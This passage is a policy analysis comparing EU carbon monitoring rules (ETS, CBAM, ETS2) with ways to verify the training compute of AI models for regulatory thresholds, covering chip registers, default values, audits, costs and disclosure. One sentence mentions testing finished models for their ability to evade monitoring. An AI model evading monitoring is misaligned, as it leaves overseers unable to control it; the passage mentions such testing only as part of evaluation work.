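Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for buildings, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. The supply chain is also narrow, with one company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Authorities could record chips as they leave the factory, then check the location and owner of a random sample until the chips are scrapped. If 1% of the registered chips were missing, a check of 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

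A register would be weakest for chips sold before it began, because inspectors would have to find and count them. Erben and colleagues suggest starting with public announcements, such as Meta's plan to acquire 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and requiring sellers to disclose large sales. But most sellers and large clusters are outside the EU, so the AI Office would depend on other governments for much of the register.

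If inspectors found 3,000 undeclared chips, they could use the delivery date to calculate the maximum computation the chips could have done. They would still need the logs or an engineer's account to learn whether the chips had trained a model.

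## Verifying producers in other countries

EU officials can't enter a steel mill in India or fine its owner for a false emissions report. The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) gets emissions data from foreign factories by charging the companies that import their goods. The EU's AI Office faces a similar problem with developers that train models outside the EU.

CBAM covers imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. It applies the ETS carbon price to the emissions from making them, so that EU producers don't lose business to foreign competitors that pay nothing for carbon.

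### What the importer owes

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/956* (2023), as amended in October 2025, the importer must surrender one certificate for each tonne of emissions from producing the goods. The importer can deduct an amount that reflects the free allowances EU producers still receive. It can also deduct a carbon price paid in the country of origin, which gives foreign governments a reason to charge one themselves.

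Importers have been liable since 1 January 2026 but haven't yet had to pay. Member states will start selling certificates on 1 February 2027. By 30 September 2027, importers must submit their first declaration and surrender certificates for their 2026 imports.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/956 establishing a carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2025) exempts companies that import no more than 50 tonnes of goods a year, not counting electricity and hydrogen. A company that exceeds the limit owes certificates for all of that year's imports. Authorities disregard arrangements that have no genuine commercial purpose and serve mainly to stay under the limit, such as splitting purchases among several companies. A similar rule could support the ownership test suggested earlier for companies that modify each other's models.

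The number of certificates depends on the tonnes imported and the emissions per tonne. Customs authorities record the tonnes and send them to the Commission automatically, so only the emissions per tonne have to come from abroad. A foreign factory may register with the Commission, calculate its emissions using EU methods and hire an accredited verifier to check them. Its customers can then use the verified figure, but otherwise they must use a default value.

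If a factory's false figure leaves an importer short of certificates, the importer must surrender the missing ones and pay the ETS penalty for each. The authority may reduce the penalty if the factory or the verifier supplied the wrong information. CBAM's penalties don't apply to the factory, so the importer has to protect itself through its contract with the producer.

### How the EU sets the defaults

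The default is the exporting country's average emissions per tonne of the product, plus a mark-up. If the Commission lacks reliable data for that country, it uses the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions per tonne.

The mark-up makes the default less attractive to factories that are dirtier than their country's average. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2025/2621* (2025), a Norwegian page that quotes the Commission's reasoning, explains that the Commission could not easily verify how much foreign factories differ, so it based the mark-up on the variation among EU factories. If foreign factories vary more, the dirtiest can still gain from using the default.

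The mark-up for most goods is 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028, according to OPIS's *Provisional CBAM Calculation Values Pass Committee Vote*. S&P Global's *Fertilizer goods gain lower markups to default values, to curb price increases* (2025) reports a mark-up of only 1% for fertilisers, and electricity has none. The Commission phased in the mark-up partly because it expected too few verifiers at first.

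Officials compiled the default tables in a hurry and made copying errors. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1740* (2026) describes the corrections of July 2026, which apply retroactively. Some values for Taiwanese steel were wrong. Values for alloys from Zambia and Zimbabwe were missing, which left importers with a fallback figure at least as high as the correct one. Any authority that sets defaults for compute would need a similar way to correct its mistakes.

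### A tonne of Indian steel

In May 2026, S&P Global reported that the Indian producer JSW Steel put the emissions of its hot-rolled coil at 1.8 to 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. The company was still seeking third-party certification. Greensutra's *What CBAM default values apply to steel exports from Türkiye?* lists India's CBAM default for such steel as 4.28, which the mark-up raises to 4.71 in 2026.

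The deduction for free allowances depends on an EU benchmark, which is 1.37 according to Argus' *Traders offer CBAM paid import at discount to NW EU HRC* (2025). In 2026 the importer deducts 97.5% of this benchmark. The table assumes the same benchmark in both cases and uses the first certificate price, €75.36.

| Per tonne of steel | Default | Mill's own figure, if verified |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions (tonnes) | 4.71 | 1.90 |
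| Deduction (tonnes) | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Certificates owed | 3.37 | 0.56 |
| Cost | €254 | €43 |

Verified data would save the importer about €211 per tonne, or €2.1 million on a shipment of 10,000 tonnes. For comparison, Argus put the price of Indian coil before carbon costs at around €470 per tonne. At the same certificate price, the saving would grow to €276 per tonne in 2028, when the mark-up reaches 30%.

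The mark-up accounts for only 0.43 tonnes of the 2.81-tonne gap between the two emissions figures. The rest could be because JSW's mills are much cleaner than the Indian average, the default is too high, or the company counts emissions differently. A trader told S&P Global that some Asian mills had calculated figures far below the defaults by using export volumes instead of total output, or by assigning emission cuts from across the company to selected products. Nothing suggests that JSW did either, but a verifier has to check for such practices.

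### Visits and licences abroad

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2546* (2025) requires verifiers to visit every factory in person in its first year of verification. In the next year, the verifier may visit by video or skip the visit if the risks are low and the factory hasn't changed significantly. Verifiers should visit in person at least every two years, although power plants can qualify for longer gaps. Unlike in the ETS, the verifier doesn't need an authority's approval to skip an in-person visit.

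As in the ETS, a verifier may also use video in exceptional circumstances. If the verifier can neither visit the factory nor meet the conditions for an exception, it can't verify the data, and the importer has to use the default.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2551* (2025) allows only the EU's national accreditation bodies to license CBAM verifiers, but a firm based outside the EU may apply to any of them. For example, Haas (2026) reports in *CARES secures accreditation for EU CBAM verification* that the Dutch body licensed CARES, a British certifier of reinforcing steel. The EU can therefore use local firms in other countries without first making agreements with those countries' governments.

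### The first year

Verifiers got their accreditation late. The European Commission (2026) published its guidance for verifiers on 24 August, and they could apply for access to the CBAM registry from 1 September. TÜV SÜD, a large German testing company, was accredited on 18 November, according to Pollution Online's *TÜV SÜD Receives CBAM Accreditation* (2026). Verifiers have until September 2027 to finish checking the 2026 data. They must visit every factory in person in its first year, so some producers with good data may not find a verifier in time.

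We will not know how many importers rely on defaults until they file their declarations. Before CBAM began, some traders were betting that they would not have to use the defaults. In December 2025, Argus found one offering Indian coil at €10 below its north European price index, when April futures on that index traded at about €665. With the default, the steel would have cost about €740. IISD's *Navigating EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2026) estimates that the 2026 default adds €87 to €150 per tonne for flat-rolled steel from Vietnam.

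SteelOrbis' *Turkish steel sector* (2026) reports that Turkish exporters object that the defaults don't reflect their low-carbon production. Türkiye's default for hot-rolled flat steel is 2.43 before the mark-up, far below India's, because many Turkish mills melt scrap in electric furnaces. But a national average still overstates the cleanest mills' emissions, and a mill can't use verified data instead if it can't find a verifier.

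Accurate data can't prevent resource shuffling, in which a company sends its cleanest goods to the EU and sells the rest elsewhere. Suppose a company has two mills that each make a million tonnes of steel, one emitting 1 tonne of CO2 per tonne of steel and the other 2.5. If it supplies 500,000 tonnes to the EU equally from both, that steel's emissions average 1.75 tonnes of CO2 per tonne. If it supplies all of it from the cleaner mill instead, its EU customers need 375,000 fewer certificates, but the company's total emissions stay the same.

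According to EUROMETAL's *EC publishes sector-specific CBAM guidance for iron and steel*, producers must generally average the emissions of goods made by different production routes within the same factory. A company can still choose which of its factories supplies the EU. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would extend CBAM to more finished goods and add measures against circumvention.

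CBAM also gives other governments a reason to adopt EU methods, since their exporters could then use one set of records for both systems. Dünnenberger and colleagues advise governments to publish emissions data in a CBAM-compatible form and to accredit verifiers at home where possible. Domestic accreditation would not be enough for CBAM, but an EU accreditation body may consider it as evidence of competence.

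### A model trained abroad

Like the Indian mill, a developer that wants European customers has a reason to provide data, in this case on compute, because the Commission can restrict a model or take it off the EU market. The AI Act generally requires non-EU developers to appoint an authorised representative, who could fill the importer's role. Legislators could make the representative liable for a false compute figure.

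A developer's representative may be a small office with one client, with less to lose from a penalty than an importer has. CBAM requires importers without a two-year record to provide a bank guarantee for the certificates they are likely to owe. A representative could likewise provide a guarantee of, say, €15 million, so that the Commission could collect a penalty without pursuing the developer abroad.

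If the developer refused to provide data, the Commission could assume a default compute figure based on recent audited models with similar test results. A national average would be useless because one country's models can differ in compute by a factor of a thousand. If five comparable models had used 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, the Commission would assume the highest figure and treat the new model as above the threshold. A developer that had used only 4 × 10^24 FLOP could avoid the extra duties by providing audited records.

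A default adds no duties for a model already above the threshold, so the Commission would have to make audited data a condition of offering such a model in the EU. A developer could still engage in a form of resource shuffling by keeping its largest model for other markets and using the distillation gap to offer a smaller one in the EU.

CBAM's treatment of bought-in materials would suit AI models built on other models. A steelmaker that buys pig iron must include the emissions from making it. It may use the supplier's figure only with a verification report, and if it can't identify the country of origin, it must use the default value for the country with the highest emissions. A developer that reused weights without an audited compute figure could similarly be required to assume the highest plausible total. This would close the gap described earlier for developers who modify a model but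 can't find out how much compute the original used, though small modifications would still need the exemption.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Customs officers can stop a shipment of steel and weigh it, but a developer can serve European users from a computer in another country without the model ever passing through customs. The Commission could still put pressure on European cloud companies, app stores and business customers, though this would work best against developers that sell openly and earn a lot in the EU.

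Open weights are harder to control because anyone can download them and the developer may have no European revenue to lose. The law could treat a company that offers the model commercially in the EU as the importer, but that company would rarely have the training logs. A high default would penalise the European user without giving the original developer much reason to cooperate. The law would not reach people who run the model on their own computers.

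A foreign government may also bar inspectors, as German officials found when they needed China's consent to visit offset projects. If a country refuses inspections of its steel mills, much of the harm falls on that country, because its exporters face the default and European buyers can turn to other mills. A leading AI model may have few alternatives, so the EU could be reluctant to exclude it. The foreign government may also consider its clusters too sensitive to open to inspectors for the sake of European sales.

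Inspections abroad to enforce American export controls on AI chips depend heavily on cooperation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that tracing a foreign company's chips may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because it requires company records and possibly site visits.

Inspectors can be deceived even when they visit in person. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to the charges, they showed inspectors non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check people's credentials in advance and test whether the equipment works. A compute auditor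 could test the equipment by running a job of known size on randomly chosen machines.

Some checks need less access. One measures how quickly a chip responds to a trusted server. A chip that responds within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective for checking location, but it doesn't show what the chip computed.

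### Recognising each other's auditors

If governments accepted each other's auditors, a developer could have one audit at home and use it everywhere, and no foreign inspector would need to enter its data centres. Within the EU, each member state must accept CBAM verifiers accredited in another if the body that accredited them has passed a peer evaluation or, in some cases, is still undergoing one. A body that fails must stop accrediting verifiers until it passes.

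For compute, governments would first have to agree on what an auditor counts. An American audit that left out privately generated training data could be accurate and still be useless for the EU threshold. Governments would also need common rules on auditor independence, including how recently an auditor may have worked for a developer, and would have to tell each other when they suspend an audit firm. Each country would need access to the other's audit files, or at least the right to have a sample of audits repeated.

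Most countries have no body that accredits compute auditors, so there are few foreign accreditations to recognise yet. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the United States doesn't accredit independent auditors even for checking chip exports. The EU could begin as it did with CBAM, by letting foreign firms apply to its own accreditation bodies. An American firm accredited in the EU could then audit an American developer in the United States, if the developer agreed and American law allowed the firm to report the result.

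Rival governments would find it harder to recognize each other's auditors, because each might suspect the other of telling its auditors to overlook a secret training run. Peer evaluators could observe audits in the other country, but the hosts would choose what they saw. It would be better for each government to give the other's auditors the tampered-records exam suggested earlier for licensing. The exam would show whether the auditors were competent, but not whether they would report a violation by their own country's leading developer.

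## What monitoring costs and how small emitters are treated

An operator needs a monitoring plan, working meters and a verifier whether its site emits 10,000 tonnes a year or a million. Monitoring therefore costs small sites far more per tonne. The EU has responded with simpler rules, exemptions and a separate system for buildings and road transport that regulates fuel suppliers. Auditing the compute used in a small training run would also cost nearly as much as auditing a large one.

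### What operators pay

*Transaction costs for firms in the EU ETS* (Jaraitė, Convery and Di Maria, 2010) studied Irish companies in the system's early years. The largest firms, which produced over half the emissions, spent an average of €0.05 per tonne on administration. Small firms spent €2.02 per tonne, which was more than 18% of the allowance price at the time. At an allowance price of €80, €2.02 would be 2.5%, so the burden has probably shrunk relative to the price, unless administrative costs have risen just as fast.

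Small emitters in Germany also faced higher costs per tonne than large ones. Heindl's *Transaction Costs and Tradable Permits* (2012) found costs of up to €1.00 per tonne for small emitters. ZEW's *Management of EU Emissions Trading Scheme Causes High Costs* reports that firms emitting more than 100,000 tonnes, about a quarter of those regulated, paid less than €0.10 per tonne. Heindl estimated the total for all German firms at €8.7 million a year.

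The most detailed figures come from *Assessment of Costs to UK Participants of Compliance with Phase III* (Talbot, 2016), which asked British operators how much staff time and money they spent because of the ETS, not counting the cost of allowances. The table covers operators that answered for a single site. Costs include one-off set-up work and the first year of monitoring, reporting and verification.

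| Annual emissions (tonnes) | Sites | Average cost | Average cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25,000, opted out of the main scheme | 21 | £13,214 | £2.19 |
| Under 25,000, main scheme | 18 | £17,752 | £2.83 |
| 25,000 to 50,000 | 9 | £18,449 | £0.59 |
| 50,000 to 500,000 | 15 | £36,441 | £0.34 |
| Above 500,000 | 9 | £30,471 | £0.03 |

The samples are small, and the differences in average cost between the bands are not statistically significant. Costs also ranged from a few thousand pounds to about £100,000 for a single site. Six offshore sites averaged £55,075, more than twice the onshore figure, partly because meters are hard to install and calibrate at sea.

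The three countries' figures aren't directly comparable because each study counted costs differently, but the pattern is better supported than any single figure. *Monitoring, reporting and verifying emissions in the climate economy* (Bellassen et al., 2015) compared carbon pricing schemes and found that the size of the source was the main influence on cost per tonne in all of them.

### Why small sites pay more per tonne

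Suppose two British sites in the main scheme emit 10,000 tonnes and 1 million tonnes a year, and each pays the average for its band:

| | Small site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions (tonnes) | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| First-year cost | £17,752 | £30,471 |
| Cost per tonne | £1.78 | £0.03 |

The large site emits 100 times as much but pays only 1.7 times as much, so the small site's cost per tonne is 58 times the large site's. A straight line through the two points gives a fixed cost of about £17,600 plus 1.3 pence per tonne, which would make more than 99% of the small site's cost fixed. Medium-sized sites paid more than the largest ones, so real costs don't follow a straight line. But Heindl found that, at 5,000 or 10,000 tonnes, doubling a firm's emissions cut its cost per tonne by almost half, as one would expect if nearly all the cost were fixed.

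Most of the work doesn't grow with the amount of fuel burned. A site that burns more gas needs a larger meter, but the verifier still checks one set of records. The number of source streams has more effect. Talbot found that about half of main-scheme operators' monitoring costs, £2,333 out of £4,696 a year, went to de minimis streams, which together make up less than 2% of a site's emissions. Some operators said staff had to record these streams by hand, while meters on the main fuel supply were easier to automate.

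### What the EU's reliefs give up

The EU offers small emitters several kinds of relief, some of which depend on the member state:

| Relief | Who can use it | Loss of accuracy or coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Lower tiers and standard values | Sites below 25,000 tonnes a year | Larger errors at each site |
| Standard monitoring plans | Simple sites, if the member state offers templates | Less attention to unusual equipment |
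| No site visit | Some simple or small sites | The verifier can't find a boiler missing from the plan |
| Exclusion from the ETS with equivalent measures | Sites below 25,000 tonnes, if the member state allows it | Weaker checks, and no duty to surrender allowances |
| Full exemption | Sites below 2,500 tonnes, if the member state allows it | No ETS price and no equivalent measures |

The lost accuracy matters less for the system's total than for a single site. If a 10,000-tonne site measures its fuel to within 7.5%, its total could be wrong by 750 tonnes, worth €60,000 at €80 a tonne. For 100 such sites with independent errors, the combined uncertainty is only 7,500 tonnes out of a million, half of what the strictest tier allows for a single site emitting a million tonnes. But shared errors don't cancel. If all 100 sites used a standard value that was 3% too low, the combined total would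 be 30,000 tonnes too low.

Excluding small emitters from the main scheme saves the most money. In the UK, sites that opted out spent £3,900 a year on continuing work, compared with £17,700 in the main scheme, not counting regulators' fees of just under £3,000 in both. The opted-out sites produced 1% of emissions but bore 10% of the administrative costs. Talbot also compared them with main-scheme sites emitting 25,000 to 50,000 tonnes. Without the main scheme's extra tasks, such as mandatory verification, the two groups' costs were almost the same (£13,214 and £13,817), so the saving seems to come mainly from dropping those tasks rather than from the sites being simpler.

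The exclusion also removes the private verifier where an operator has a reason to underreport. A site that emits 26,000 tonnes could avoid surrendering allowances by reporting 24,900. Dünnenberger and colleagues note that excluded sites must still monitor whether they exceed the limit, but without a verifier the authority has to check this itself.

The EU eased the rules for small aircraft operators but kept some outside evidence of their emissions. CE Delft's *ETS Aviation small emitters* reports that 90% of aircraft operators emitted less than 25,000 tonnes a year and together produced 0.8% of the emissions covered, while compliance cost each of them about €10,000. They may now use an estimating tool from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, instead of having their emissions verified. Some can generate their report directly from Eurocontrol's data. The estimates are less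 exact than fuel records, but the flight data come from an organisation that doesn't have to surrender allowances for the emissions.

### Regulating the fuel supplier

Verifying the emissions of every car and gas boiler in Europe would be impractical, even with exemptions. For buildings, road transport and small industry, the EU created a second emissions trading system, ETS2, which applies upstream, to fuel suppliers. They monitor the fuel they sell, calculate the emissions from burning it and pass the carbon price on to their customers. According to the European Commission's *About the ETS2*, monitoring began in 2025, accredited verifiers check the data from 2026, and suppliers will have to surrender allowances once the system is fully operational in 2028.

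The Commission estimates that there are about 11,400 suppliers, according to the law firm HFW, made up of 7,000 oil tax warehouses, 1,400 gas suppliers and 3,000 coal suppliers. Dünnenberger and colleagues give a figure of a few hundred, which appears far too low. Even 11,400 is tiny compared with the millions of people who burn the fuel. Before the EU delayed the start, the planned total for 2027 was about 1 billion allowances, according to Emissierechten.nl, a Dutch site on emissions trading. That averages about 88,000 tonnes per supplier, enough to make the fixed cost of verification small per tonne. Suppliers below 1,000 tonnes get a simplified procedure.

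Most of these fuel suppliers already pay fuel duty, so they have sales records that tax officials can check. But a supplier may not know what happens to the fuel after the sale. If it sells gas to a factory in the older ETS, both could pay for the same emissions. To help prevent this, the European Commission has added a reporting duty for ETS sites.

A fuel supplier can calculate emissions without visiting its customers, because a litre of diesel releases nearly the same amount of carbon dioxide in a van as in a tractor. This upstream approach would not work for a cement kiln, where much of the carbon dioxide comes from limestone. ZEW suggests charging small emitters through the price of fuel and requiring only large ones to trade allowances, as Australia did at the time.

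### What a compute audit might cost

Compute audits have no price history, so the figures here are estimates based on assumptions. The number of developers is also uncertain. Bertuzzi expected "tens of models" to pass the EU threshold. If that means 30 to 60 models, and each developer has two to four of them, then 8 to 30 developers are above it. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which would come from 3 to 10 developers at the same ratio.

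For the 20,000-chip run used in earlier sections, an audit might cost:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Audit team and reviewer | 150 days at €2,000 | €300,000 |
| Second team rechecking part of the run | 40 days at €2,000 | €80,000 |
| Repeating a short stretch of training | 40,000 chip-hours at €2 | €80,000 |
| Developer's own staff | 240 days at €1,000 | €240,000 |
| Security vetting, secure workspace and travel | Lump sum | €100,000 |
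| Total | | €800,000 |

The real cost could easily be half or double this. The next table compares the estimate with the cost of chip time, using the same price per chip-hour and chips that achieve 40% of a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second:

| Training run (FLOP) | Cost of chip time | Audit as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €1.4 million | 58% |
| 10^25 | €14 million | 5.8% |
| 6.2 × 10^25 (the 20,000-chip run) | €86 million | 0.9% |
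| 10^26 | €139 million | 0.6% |

These shares overstate the burden, because developers also pay for researchers, data and failed experiments. Small runs would need fewer chip-hours for the repeat, but most of the audit cost would remain. If the audit cost twice as much, it would still add less than 2% to the chip bill for the 20,000-chip run, but it would add almost 12% for a run of 10^25 FLOP, a noticeable expense for a small company.

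Auditing 40 runs a year at €800,000 each would cost €32 million. For comparison, Talbot's figures imply that nearly a thousand British industrial sites together spent about £19 million a year on ETS administration. A developer with several models could pay less per run, because the auditor could reuse the chip inventory and much of what it had learned about the logging system.

### Do small developers need lighter rules?

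The EU threshold already exempts most academic groups. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about €14 million in chip time alone, more than most university projects could spend. Groups well below the threshold could show they are exempt with the chip-count upper bound described earlier. For example, a university that used 256 chips for 60 days could have performed at most 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, even with every chip at peak speed. If it used no other chips and did not start from existing weights, it would not need utilisation logs or an auditor. Groups that modify a large model are a harder case, but the exemption for small additions suggested earlier would cover most of them.

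Small companies near the threshold are the hardest case. Size-based reliefs like those in the ETS would give them simpler rules, but the compute tiers suggested earlier are strictest near the threshold. These companies should therefore meet the full standard of evidence and get help paying for it. If the levy suggested earlier were based on developers' revenue, the largest companies would cover most of the cost of small companies' audits.

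Quebec's rules offer a way to find these companies early. Sites there must report their emissions once they reach 10,000 tonnes a year but don't have to join the carbon market until they reach 25,000. If the same ratio were applied to compute, developers would have to file a short report from 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the authority would know which of them were approaching the threshold.

### Cloud companies as the upstream reporters

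Cloud companies are the closest equivalent to fuel suppliers, since they already have billing records and are far fewer than their customers. A small developer that rented all its chips could let its cloud company generate the report, as some aircraft operators do with Eurocontrol's data.

A chip-hour, however, may be used to train a model or to answer users' questions, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of training as a litre of diesel does to a fixed amount of carbon. Any reporting limit for cloud companies would therefore involve a trade-off. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours on the chips in the table. If cloud companies reported only customers that used more than 2 million chip-hours in 90 days, a developer could avoid every report by splitting the run equally among four companies. With a limit of 500,000, it would need 14. But a customer running 232 chips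 around the clock would exceed that limit, so the authority would receive many reports about companies that had trained nothing.

Cloud reports would also miss developers that own their data centres, which probably include several of the largest. The authority could combine the two methods much as ZEW proposed for carbon, using cloud records for small developers that rent their chips and full audits for large developers and any developer close to the threshold. It would have to add up each customer's reports from all cloud companies, using the ownership test suggested earlier.

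## Differences between emissions and training compute that affect the whole regime

Even if an auditor calculated a developer's total training compute exactly, emissions and compute figures would still differ in what they measure, how the law uses them, when they become available and who may see them.

### Equal compute, unequal capability

Training compute has no fixed relationship with what a model can do, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whatever its source. Regulators can therefore add up tonnes from different sites and let operators trade them. They can also include other gases by converting them at fixed rates, with a tonne of nitrous oxide counting as more than 250 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

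In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Public estimates had typically been too high. One example, in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), is commenter Vladimir Nesov's guess that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, Nesov assumed half as much chip time and a number format with half the peak speed, which cut the estimate to a quarter.

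Nobody has audited Anthropic's statement, but a deliberate understatement is less likely because the company has also asked for a rule that would cover more of its own models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said Anthropic had supported a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs in California but had recommended 10^25 since June. He argued that the higher threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

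Training is also becoming more efficient, at an uncertain rate. One measure is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Improvement in capability scores did not speed up as much, and researchers disagree about why. Nesov guesses that the methods introduced in 2026 are worth about as much as tripling the compute. If methods improved that much every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, well below the EU threshold.

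A single conversion factor, like the one emissions rules use for nitrous oxide, would not correct for this, because many improvements raise efficiency more on large training runs than on small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. A regulator would need a different factor for each size of run and each combination of methods, and developers keep their methods secret.

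Erben and colleagues identified two ways in which a compute threshold could fail. Developers might keep improving old base models with later training that uses little compute, or efficiency might grow faster than training runs do. In 2025 they saw no sign of the first problem and considered the second more pressing. They also noted that rising efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold, while a regulator's limited staff is a reason to raise it. The higher threshold they recommended, 10^26, would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

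David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. He argues that it would burden smaller developers and says leading models use about 100 times as much compute, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. His figure is compatible with Anthropic's statement, which covers most of its models but not necessarily its largest. Legislators can't tell how many models each threshold would cover, because they have only guesses and whatever developers choose to disclose.

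The alternatives to measuring compute also have problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, according to Radar Digital. Companies also measure loss on different texts. Anthropic would rather test finished models, along with their ability to evade monitoring and their role in building new systems. But capabilities are becoming harder to test, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, a METR study by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026).

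### A price per tonne and a threshold for FLOP

When an emissions allowance costs €80, an operator saves €80 for each tonne it cuts or hides, whether its site emits 10,000 tonnes or a million. Under a compute threshold, the saving from hiding a given amount of compute depends on how far the developer's total is above the threshold. Suppose the duties that apply above 10^25 FLOP cost €5 million. A developer that used 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP can avoid the whole cost by hiding 6% of its total. One that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have to hide 80%, and hiding less would save it nothing.

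The developer could also avoid the duties legally, by stopping a little early or moving work into activities that the rules don't count. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of training compute rewards designs that comply on paper but defeat the definition's purpose. A carbon price also changes how companies behave, but a steelworks that cuts its emissions by 6% does 6% less damage. A developer that avoids the duties by trimming 6% from a training run still has nearly the same model.

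Legislators could introduce the duties in stages. If four thresholds each added €1.25 million of cost, a developer just above one would gain a quarter as much from cheating as it would if a single threshold added the full €5 million. Developers would still have the most reason to cheat just above a threshold and almost none elsewhere.

AI developers are also less likely than ETS operators to press for accurate figures from their competitors. ETS operators share one emissions cap, so each has a reason to want the others' figures checked. The AI Act sets no shared cap on compute, so a developer that underreports doesn't use up permits that others need. Rivals may resent a developer that skips safety work, but their loss is harder to see and to price.

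### When the figure arrives

An operator can wait until September 2027 to surrender an allowance for a tonne emitted in January 2026. The delay does little harm, because carbon dioxide does its damage over decades and the operator can correct an error by surrendering more allowances. But a trained model might be stolen, or cause harm inside the company that made it, long before an annual report was due, and a later payment wouldn't undo the theft or the harm.

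Erben and colleagues compare six points at which a developer could notify the authority:

| Point | Timing | What the developer knows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Design ideas, approximate size, most compute available | Very high uncertainty |
| 2. Architecture design | 1 to 3 months before | Design, rough parameter count, amount of data | Compute estimate still uncertain |
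| 3. Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Tested design and settings | Method may still change |
| 4. Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, chips set aside | Little time for the authority to prepare |
| 5. Start of training | Day 0 | First actual readings | Late for prevention |
| 6. End of training | Usually 2 to 6 months later | Final total | Too late for prevention |

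They recommend the fourth point, when the estimate is reliable but the developer has not yet used most of the compute. Their study is inconsistent about how early this is. The table puts it at most two weeks before training, but in the summary they recommend a first notice three to four weeks before.

The difference matters because the AI Act gives developers two weeks to give notice after they know they will cross the threshold. If a developer commits its chips ten days before training and takes the full two weeks, the notice arrives on the fourth day of the run. If it commits them four weeks before, the AI Office has at least two weeks' warning. A deadline set a fixed number of days before training starts would remove this uncertainty, but only for runs with a clear start.

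An early notice can only describe a plan. Erben and colleagues propose that it include the chips for each stage, the expected utilisation, the number format, and the shortest and longest likely duration. The developer would file again when training ended and when the model was final. They also mention asking developers to predict test results before the full run. If the predictions were badly wrong, the authority would learn that the developer didn't understand how its model would turn out. An auditor could confirm the compute after training, when the model would already exist.

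Some developers may stop training in separate runs and instead update a model continuously. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a developer should give notice when it commits to a programme that it expects will pass the threshold within a set period. Nesov infers from the published loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic are probably continuing to pretrain existing models. If so, compute is becoming more like a factory's steady emissions, and regular reports would suit it better than one-off notices. Annual reports would be too slow, since a developer could release several versions in a year.

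### Published totals and secret training runs

Governments publish emissions totals for individual sites, so outsiders can test them, as researchers did for American power plants. AI developers generally keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. IT之家 reports that McCandlish acknowledged Anthropic's disclosure had a competitive downside but thought the subject had become too important to stay silent about.

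Rivals can learn little from a compute total alone. If they also have the model's test scores, they can work out how efficient the developer's methods are, and the logs and code behind the total could help them copy those methods. The same problem arose when METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers. METR published its main conclusions and listed the important evidence it had to leave out.

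A compute auditor could do the same, but readers couldn't repeat the calculation. They would depend on the second audit team and the authority to catch mistakes that outside researchers might find in emissions data.

Rival governments would have even less reason to share their records. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, assumes that each side may try to cheat and to steal the other's secrets. Devices in the data centre would record the traffic between machines but give the foreign verifier only cryptographic fingerprints of it. The verifier would later choose some fingerprints at random, and the owner would have to load the matching records into an isolated computer. That computer would release only an answer in an agreed format, such as whether a job followed the rules. Guards, cameras and inspections would protect the equipment.

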